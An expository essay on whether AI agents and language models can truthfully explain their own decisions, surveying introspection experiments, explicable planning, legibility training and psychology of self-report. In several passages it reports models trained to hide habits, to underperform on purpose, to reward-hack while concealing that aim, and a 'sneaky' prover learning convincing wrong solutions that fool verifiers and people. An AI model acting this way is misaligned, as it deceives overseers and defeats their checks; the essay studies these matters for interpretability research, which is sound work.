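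A third task supports the view that similarity is what matters. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns of activation that respond to particular inputs. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. All the explainers received the feature itself as input, so the Llama-3.1-8B copy had no information that the others lacked. It and its near relatives were better at interpreting activations like their own.

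### Reported weights and actual weights

To explain a choice between two roads, a model has to report how much each consideration counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can do this. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who chooses between condos and a Thor who chooses between refrigerators. Each had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and preferred the option with the higher total

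w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>5</sub>x<sub>5</sub>,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, and one condo is half a unit higher than another on both. The difference in its favour is 30 − 40 = −10, so Macbeth picks the other condo.

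Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then used 50 new choices per decision-maker to estimate the weights the models had learned. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlations between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

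| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before these preferences were instilled | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them by common sense, and they couldn't look back at their choices, which were in other conversations. Based on the squared correlations, the reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in the actual weights at first, and over half after training. Training on reports also made the models' reports more accurate for choices they had never been trained to make, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

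This is good evidence that a model can accurately report influences that don't appear in its text. It isn't a full test of privileged access, because the study didn't test whether an outside model could infer the weights from the same choices. It also doesn't establish grounding because, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspecting.

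Atkinson and colleagues tested grounding directly by looking for computation that the decision and the report share. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose inner workings are open to inspection, and trained them only on choices. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore be good at a task long before it can report accurately how it does the task. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their real preferences.

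Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each matching an accurate reporter with an inaccurate one that made similar choices. They had taught each model one new decision-maker's preferences by adding a small set of weights, and they estimated how much each part of this addition contributed to the decision and to the report. They compared the two patterns of contributions using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36).

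The patterns also differed in location. In accurate reporters, the decision and the report both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In inaccurate ones, the report still relied most on layer 38, but the decision relied most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words.

To check that the shared parts mattered, the researchers switched on only the parts that were most important for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is the best evidence so far that a model's report about a choice can have the same cause as the choice. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so an engineer couldn't use them to decide whether to trust a particular model.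 A model with a low score may also report correctly for some unrelated reason. The choices were also much simpler than planning a day's deliveries, because they depended only on a weighted sum of five numbers.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports are grounded in its internal state by changing that state and observing whether the reports changed too. To represent the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a text in capitals and subtracted its activations for an ordinary text. Adding the difference to the model's activations in another conversation injects the concept without changing the input. Lindsey told the model that such injections might occur and asked whether it noticed one.

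Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it seemed to detect an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and other models did so less often. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in such a reply, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented. However, the two most capable models tested did best, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

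In another experiment, Lindsey asked a question closer to one a customer would ask. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was evidently using its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Such reports can also be manipulated, since the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

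Singh and colleagues accept that this method tests privileged access, since the injection leaves no trace in the input. But they doubt that the model recognises the injection as a change to its internal state, and think it may only be noticing that something is unusual. To find out, they added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often mistook these trials for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

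They also propose a stricter condition than grounding, which is that the model must represent its own states as states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would give accurate, grounded reports without examining itself in any meaningful sense. This distinction can matter even to a customer who only wants accurate reports, because such a program detects only the event that triggers it and would not help the van's model explain why it took I-90.

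Ferrara tested eight smaller models with public weights and found no ability to report changes to their computation. In over 78,000 measurements, Ferrara altered part of a model's computation, or only pretended to, and asked what had changed. Given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered run, the model's answers identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the activations did contain information about the change in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated its strength, where a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even when the kind of alteration was new to it.

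A model may find it easier to report where its activations were altered. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the alteration came a few layers later. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, where chance is 11.1%. An alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model can succeed at this task without much access to the rest of its computation.

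In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers also asked models to locate a change. They scored only the first token of each answer, so the models had no text of their own to infer the answer from, and the results support a causal link between the change and the report. This is evidence of grounding, but for a change that the experimenters created. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that an accurate report may depend on another signal that usually accompanies the one it describes. If that happened in the van, the model might correctly report that it was weighing tolls heavily, but only because its text mentioned a toll road.

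### Adapters that report learned behaviour

Since untrained models report so little, some researchers add a component to help them report more. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model. They made hundreds of copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. One copy introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these copies describe its habit when asked a general question. In a second round of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

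One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with harmful or suspicious habits. Other researchers had trained these models not to disclose their habits. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right for 59% of models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best method. That method used only the models' outputs, so the test shows only a small advantage over an outside observer. The adapter and the questions were the same for every model, so differences between the reports must have come largely from the models' own weights. This is better evidence that the reports are grounded in the models themselves.

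The adapter also produced false confessions. Two models had learned to underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of their reports mentioned something like this, but so did 15.8% of reports from similar models that had not learned to do it. An engineer would need to investigate such a report before accepting it.

An adapter can also reveal a model's habits without revealing the reasons behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied one to a model that had learned 52 tricks for getting higher scores from the program that graded it, and that hid this aim. The adapter revealed 16 of the tricks, up from 2 without it, but the aim never appeared in the model's answers. Similarly, an adapter might reveal that the van's model tends to follow dispatchers' notes, without showing that a note decided today's route.

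### Does learning to report change the decisions?

Training a model to describe its choices adjusts the same network that makes them, so it could also change the choices. Binder and colleagues found that training Llama to predict its own behaviour changed that behaviour slightly, so they trained GPT-4o to predict the trained version. They also considered whether training had made the models more predictable, and got the same results when they compared prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally varied.

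Plunkett and colleagues reported how much training improved the models' reports, but not whether the models still made the same choices afterwards. If training had moved a model's choices closer to its descriptions, some of the agreement between them would have come from changing the decisions. An engineer could check the van's model by giving it the same thousand trips before and after such training, then counting how many routes changed and how many minutes the changes added.

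Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training only the copy. The original chooses routes exactly as before, and the copy answers questions about it. This requires memory for a second set of weights, and the explanation comes from a model that closely resembles the decision-maker but is separate from it. Engineers can get a similar arrangement with much less memory by using an adapter, if they attach it only when someone asks a question and remove it before the next decision.

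Atkinson and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent's developer might have to choose between a model that learns a task quickly and one that can describe what it has learned. One of their medium-sized models reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. However, restricting the training in this way can slow learning.

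Asking an agent for a report can affect its later decisions even without any training. If the customer asks during a trip, the question and answer become part of the text the model processes before its next decision. A model that has just defended I-90 may be more inclined to stay on it. The harness can prevent this by asking in a separate conversation, as Plunkett and colleagues did, but then the model has to recreate the relevant states instead of using the ones from the original decision.

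All these experiments used short tasks, such as choosing an option or completing a sentence, so they don't show whether training a model to report its reasons would make it worse at making long plans.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Researchers also judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model would do in other situations, a property called counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. A predictor, either a person or another model, first sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses the model's answer to the new one. The predictor then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. If 70% of guesses are right without explanations and 80% are right with them, the explanations improve accuracy by 10 percentage points.

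For example, the van's model might explain that it always takes the quicker road. Based on that explanation, a predictor would expect it to take Route 520 on a day when Route 520 is quicker but the dispatcher's note favours I-90. If the note actually decided the first trip, the model will take I-90, and the explanation will have made the prediction worse.

An explanation can pass this test even when the behaviour it describes is foolish. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". A user who knows this rule can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept. The paper proposes using such predictions as a training signal, so that a model learns to write explanations that make its behaviour easier to predict.

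The results so far are inconsistent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five predictors of varying ability, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations did not improve the predictors' accuracy. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the models confidently described what would change their answers and were often wrong. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found a positive result because they used different tasks.

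Most of these predictors were language models, which are cheap to test but may not respond to an explanation as a customer would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a design that also uses human participants and compares reasoning written before an answer with justifications written after it.

Counterfactual simulatability tests neither privileged access nor grounding. An outsider who had watched the van for a month might write "it follows the dispatcher's notes", and this would help a customer predict the next trip as much as the same sentence from the model. That may be enough for a customer who only wants to know what the van will do tomorrow, but an investigator who wants to know what caused yesterday's choice would still need evidence that the sentence describes the process that produced that choice.

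## When does the demand for explanations change the plans themselves?

An agent may choose a worse plan because it is easier to explain. A designer can build this preference into a planner by penalizing plans that need longer explanations. A language model can acquire a similar preference through training that rewards solutions people find easy to check. Faster logging or a spare processor can reduce the delay that explanations cause, but neither prevents the agent from choosing a worse plan.

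### Explaining a plan by correcting the user

A customer who is surprised by the van's route may have a false belief about the roads. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat explanation as the correction of such beliefs, a process they call model reconciliation. They compare two models of the same planning problem, the planner's and the user's. A plan needs explaining if it is the best plan in the planner's model but not in the user's. The explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, and it is complete if the plan is the best one in the corrected model.

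Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger would leave out the tuck. This user doesn't know three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the user the first fact is enough to explain the plan, because the shortest plan in the user's corrected model then includes the tuck.

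Later information can make such a minimal explanation incomplete. If the user next learns that driving requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define an explanation that stays complete whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. For Fetch, it consists of the second and third facts.

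A minimal explanation can leave out more in some problems than in others. When the researchers introduced ten errors into the user's model of a block-stacking task, two or three corrections were enough. In a logistics task with five errors, the explanation needed four or five corrections. The search for a minimal explanation also slowed sharply as the number of errors grew. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three errors and almost two hours with ten.

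None of this makes the plan worse, because the planner has already chosen it. But the method assumes that the planner knows what the user believes, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that people have much less computing ability than planners. A customer who knows every travel time may still not see why the van delivers twelve parcels in a particular order. A customer may also disagree without being mistaken. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* allows for this by letting users add their own constraints to the problem.

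A follow-up study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people explain plans by correcting each other's beliefs. Participants justified routes through a damaged building by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 people allowed unlimited corrections marked every difference, while most of the 10 who had to use as few as possible produced minimal explanations. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

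### Choosing a plan that needs less explanation

A planner can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that the user already expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) bases explicability on the tasks that people associate with each action, and turns these associations into a score from 0 to 1. Later work mostly defines a plan as explicable if its cost is close to the lowest possible in the user's model. In reality, the plan may have a high cost or even be impossible.

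Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, present a planner called MEGA that chooses the plan and the explanation together. The plan must be possible in the planner's model, and it must be the best plan in the user's corrected model. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, MEGA picks the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*),

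where |E| is the number of corrections in the explanation, C(π) is the real cost of the plan, and C* is the real cost of the best plan. The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections the planner will make to avoid one unit of extra cost. If α is zero, the planner chooses the plan that needs the fewest corrections, however slow it is. If α is large enough, the planner always chooses its own best plan and explains it.

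Suppose the van's customer expects Route 520 to take 15 minutes, I-90 to take 25 and a route through back streets to take 31. The customer is right about I-90, but Route 520 takes 40 minutes because of a traffic jam. The back streets take only 23 minutes, because a new link road saves four minutes and better-timed traffic lights save another four.

The van can justify I-90 by mentioning only the jam, but to justify the back streets it also has to mention the link road and the lights. If it left out either of these, the customer would expect the back streets to take 27 minutes and would still prefer I-90. The last three columns give the value of the formula for three settings of α, with the lowest value in bold.

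| Route | Real time | Corrections | Extra minutes | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 520 | 40 | 0 | 17 | **0.85** | 8.5 | 34 |
| I-90 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | **2** | 5 |
| Back streets | 23 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The van takes Route 520 if α is below 1/15, the back streets if α is above 1, and I-90 if α is in between. On Route 520, the customer travels the road they expected but arrives 17 minutes later than necessary. They may never ask why the van went that way, because the route looked right from the start.

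The formula gives all corrections equal weight, but Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. A designer could weight each correction separately if there were a way to find out what the user cares about.

Explanations can also become part of the plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes "self-explaining plans", in which some actions explain the others. The agent may tell the user something, or it may perform an ordinary task in a way that also changes what the user believes. For example, the van might take a road from which the customer can see the queue on the bridge. If that road is a minute slower, the explanation delays the customer by a minute.

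A planner that minimises the number of corrections needs a rule against lying. In the example, one false statement, that the back streets take ten minutes, would replace three true ones. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, and warn that a planner could otherwise deceive people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that the methods planners use to meet people's expectations also work for hiding goals and lying.

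### What MEGA's compromises cost

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated MEGA on a robot that had to take a photograph in a damaged building. Its supervisor had a map from before the disaster and expected a route that rubble now blocked. The optimal route used an opening left by a collapsed wall, and justifying it took three corrections to the map. Another route needed only one correction, but the robot had to clear rubble from a corridor. With a low α, the robot cleared the rubble. Doing that much work to avoid two corrections might be sensible if the robot could send very little data, but probably not otherwise.

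Planning this way is also slow, because MEGA has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections it considers. One bartending problem took 19 seconds when the two models had two differences and 93 minutes when they had ten. A Mars rover problem went from 8 seconds to 53 seconds. The search runs only once per problem, since changing α only changes how MEGA ranks the results. However, unless a designer can run the search in advance, the agent has to wait for it to finish before acting, even if the user never asks a question.

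The researchers tested the compromise on 27 people, who played the supervisor in a game with 12 maps. Participants saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for an incorrect one, and gave up 5 for an explanation. Some routes were the robot's best, some were explicable, and some were balanced, meaning they were worse than the best route but needed a shorter explanation.

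| Route | Average number of corrections | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

The average path cost of the explicable routes was almost three times that of the robot's best routes. The two averages come from different mixtures of maps, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller.

Participants requested explanations less often for explicable routes, but still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route on a map. Balanced routes needed shorter explanations than the robot's best routes but prompted about as many requests, presumably because both looked wrong on the old map. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper reports 447 cases, while 27 people with 12 maps each would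 produce only 324.

In the 2018 study, most participants who requested an explanation then judged the route correctly. This suggests the robot could often have taken its best route and explained it. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more likely to request explanations than the other, so a planner might do better by learning a suitable α for each user.

### Training a language model to be easy to check

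A language model has no α, but training can lead to a similar compromise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

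The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The large model, called the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do so.
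3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and repeat the process.

The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions not to accept a solution merely because it looks good. In a variant without the two roles, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, because it had learned to write convincing but wrong solutions.

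By the end of the main experiment, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the model's solutions before training, and the model solved many more problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model the researchers trained only for correct answers. This difference is called the legibility tax.

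The training also made the model better at hiding its mistakes in the sneaky role. Over successive rounds, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training was unstable when the verifier was about 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier the same size as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check the answer, from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A legible delivery schedule might prove that every customer will be at home when the van arrives, without revealing why the model chose the order of the stops.

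They also suspected that the loss of accuracy was partly avoidable, because the same text had to solve the problem and convince the verifier. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. They also trained a single model in roughly the same way as Kirchner and colleagues, and it was right only 22.3% of the time. That model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. Both the solver and the translator were small, old models, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

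The translator does not change the decision, but it has the same weakness as explainers such as REX. Kim and Lee call it faithful because its final answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of test problems, though it could give the same answer for completely different reasons.

### Reasoning that helps the model and reasoning that helps the reader

Making a model's reasoning easier to read sometimes reduces its performance very little. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that their models mixed languages in their reasoning, so they added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse.

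Other experiments show a larger conflict. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events. They used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short program-generated traces that were certain to be correct. Three of the four models learned best from the original traces. A hundred people, 25 for each type, rated the traces and gave the originals the lowest scores. The originals scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion, and the program's traces scored 4.84, yet the program's traces were among the least useful for training. The original traces may have been better for training because they contained more information, since the summaries had to be under 100 words,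 so the experiment doesn't show that being hard to read helped.

A reader may also be another model that checks the agent's work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether small models could finish a problem when given longer and longer opening parts of a stronger model's trace. It used 84,000 traces from 12 models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its traces helped the small models. Its traces were fairly concise, and a concise trace may skip steps that a weaker model needs.

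The rankings in Roytburg and colleagues' study only partly support their conclusion that the best-performing models write the least helpful traces. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind it on both. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. Comparing models that are already trained also can't show whether training one of them to write more helpful traces would make it less accurate.

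Researchers have found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make that reasoning less informative about what the model is doing.

### What happens when people explain themselves

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked people to report their thoughts during a task, because the request might change how people think. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished between thinking aloud and explaining one's thoughts. Thinking aloud only puts into words what people are already thinking, so it may slow them down but shouldn't change their thinking. When people have to explain their thoughts, they look for reasons they might not otherwise have considered, which can lead them to a different answer.

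Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies involving nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance compared with working in silence (r = −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

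Explaining can also make choices worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons chose college courses that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose.

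These findings are compatible if explaining helps when the important reasons are easy to put into words, as in many logic puzzles, but may do harm when good judgement depends on impressions that are hard to describe. Agreement with experts is also a debatable standard for judging jam, since students may have good reasons to prefer different jams.

For a symbolic planner, writing a log resembles thinking aloud, since it can change the plan only by taking up time or memory. Wilson and Schooler's result doesn't apply, because asking for reasons doesn't change the weights the planner gives to travel time and tolls. Apart from those limits on time and memory, the need to explain changes the plan only if a designer adds a penalty for explanation to the formula, as in MEGA.

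A language model is more like a person in this respect, because the reasons it writes before a decision influence that decision. If the harness prompts the van's model to justify each route before choosing one, the model may give too much weight to travel times, which are easy to state, and neglect a pattern in past deliveries that it has learned but can't describe.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six kinds of task that people do worse when they think in words. On three of them, including recognising faces, the models also did worse when they reasoned in writing. In the most extreme case, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly, though other differences between the two models may explain some of that gap. On the other three, written reasoning made no difference or helped. An engineer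 can therefore use psychology to decide where to look for harm, but would still have to test the van's model with and without the request for reasons.

Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning can also do more harm than preventing a person from thinking aloud, because a person can keep thinking without a written trace to serve as working memory.

### When explaining leads to better plans

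Questions from users can improve a plan. In one case, a planner that had to follow a user's suggestion found a better plan than its original one. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a user who hears an explanation may also want to change the planner's model instead of their own. Suppose the van proposes the back streets and mentions the new link road, and the customer replies that the link road is closed for repairs. The van can then replan before it sets off. If it had chosen an explicable route, it would have had no reason to mention the link road, and its map would still contain the mistake.

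An explanation can also help the people who build the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues describe "excuses", explanations for problems that have no solution. A program searches for changes to the starting situation that would make a plan possible, and reports them as the reason for the failure. For example, it might report that the van could deliver the parcel if the depot gate were open. If the gate is in fact open, the engineer has found an error in the model.

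Training an agent for checkability lowers its accuracy, but the agent may recover some of that loss by using a verifier to choose among several solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave each round's verifier a set of solutions, half of them correct, and recorded whether the one it rated highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often. The van's model could write several schedules and use the one the verifier rated highest, but the customer would have to wait while it wrote them all.

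## How much access to itself does an explanation require?

Logs, replays and hypothetical plans give an explainer different amounts of information about the planner, and getting more information usually takes more resources. A designer who wants to limit this needs to know how little information is enough for a true answer. That depends on the question and on what "because" means in the answer.

### A test for "because"

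Suppose the van's explainer outputs "The van took I-90 because of the traffic on Route 520." We can test this explanation by checking whether the van would still have taken I-90 without that traffic. More generally, an agent chose A because of F if changing F alone would have changed its choice.

Let D(s) be the choice that the decision procedure D makes in situation s, and suppose D(s) = A. Then F is a reason for A if some situation s′ differs from s only in F and D(s′) ≠ A. Answering the contrastive question "Why A rather than B?" requires a change that leads to the foil B, so that D(s′) = B.

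For the van, s includes travel times of 40 minutes by Route 520 and 25 minutes by I-90. If the explainer lowers the Route 520 time to 15 minutes, D gives Route 520, so the traffic is a reason for taking I-90 rather than Route 520. If it changes the colour of the parcel, D still gives I-90, so the colour is not a reason.

The test can miss a reason when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the decision, as when a traffic jam and a wind closure both kept the van off the bridge. To apply the test, the explainer has to know s and have some way of finding out D(s′).

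### A ladder of access

An agent's access to itself can range from almost none to a full understanding of its planner. The list below describes five levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it. Each of the first four entries describes two vans that an explainer with only that level of access could not tell apart, to show why it might need more.

1. Inputs and choices. The explainer knows what information reached the van and which road it took. Two vans might both receive the traffic report and take I-90, although in one of them a fault kept the report from reaching the planner.
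2. The state at the moment of decision. The explainer also knows what the planner believed and what its goal was, so it can detect the fault. But imagine that Route 520 charges a toll, and that one planner picks the quickest road while another picks the cheapest. Both have the same beliefs and the same goal of delivering the parcel, and both take I-90.
3. A copy of the decision procedure that the explainer can run. If the explainer clears the traffic in the copied state, the planner that wants the quickest road switches to Route 520 and the one that wants the cheapest stays on I-90. However, two planners can make the same choice in every situation and still work differently. When the bridge is closed, one might delete it from the map before searching, while the other times every route and throws out the closed ones at the end.
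4. The rejected alternatives and the criteria. A log shows that one planner never timed Route 520 and that the other timed it at 40 minutes before rejecting it. Yet two planners could write identical logs and still estimate travel times differently, one from distances and the other from past trips.
5. The mechanism itself. The explainer has the planner's code, or a neural network's weights and an account of what they compute. It can work out where the estimates come from and why the planner tries routes in a certain order.

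The next table gives the lowest rung that is enough for each type of question.

| Question | Lowest rung that suffices | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you take I-90? | A copy that can run | Shows which beliefs the choice depended on |
| Why not Route 520, meaning what would have been worse about it, or what would have had to be different? | A copy that can run | Produces a plan that uses Route 520, or finds a change that leads to it |
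| Why not Route 520, meaning what ruled it out at the time? | Rejected alternatives and criteria | Shows whether the planner considered it and why it stopped |
| What if I-90 had been closed? | A copy that can run | Makes the choice again with I-90 closed |
| How did you search? | The mechanism | Shows how the planner decides what to try next |

An agent cannot answer any of these questions from the planner's state alone, because the state lists everything the planner believed but not which beliefs made a difference. The agent can answer most of them by running a copy of the planner, but to answer a plain "why?" it also needs the log of alternatives when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision.

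In practice, an agent may have such a log but no copy of its decision procedure to run. It can still use the log to explain why it made a decision if the log includes the criterion it applied, which serves as a small copy of the procedure.

### Access through another module

The test for "because" doesn't depend on who runs the decision procedure. Debrief explained a simulated pilot's choices by rerunning them, without being able to read the pilot's rules. Johnson designed it to work for any subject and planned to attach it to an assistant for the people who operate NASA's deep-space tracking stations.

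The van's copy could likewise run on a computer in the delivery company's office. The planner on board would then have no information about its own reasons, but the company could still give the customer a faithful explanation. Conversely, an agent might store every state and every rejected route but be unable to explain anything because it has no program to read the record.

An agent therefore doesn't need to introspect to be explainable, but some person or system must have the right level of access to it. An agent that lacks this access to itself can at best produce a plausible guess, and there is a good deal of evidence that people often do the same.

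### People who named the wrong causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their choices and judgements by working out which causes would be plausible, often from theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by observing what went on in their minds.

In one of their experiments, 152 psychology students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman is washing her baby and accidentally lets her drown. The experiment had three steps:

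1. Some students read the whole scene. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a passage describing the baby, or without either.
2. All the students rated the scene's emotional impact on a seven-point scale.
3. The researchers then showed them the two passages and asked how each had affected the impact, or would have affected it if the student hadn't read it.

Neither passage made a detectable difference. Average ratings with and without each one differed by at most a tenth of a point. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect.

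The average of zero seems unlikely to hide real effects that cancelled out. If the 86% were right, the passage would have had to weaken the scene a great deal for the few remaining readers. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

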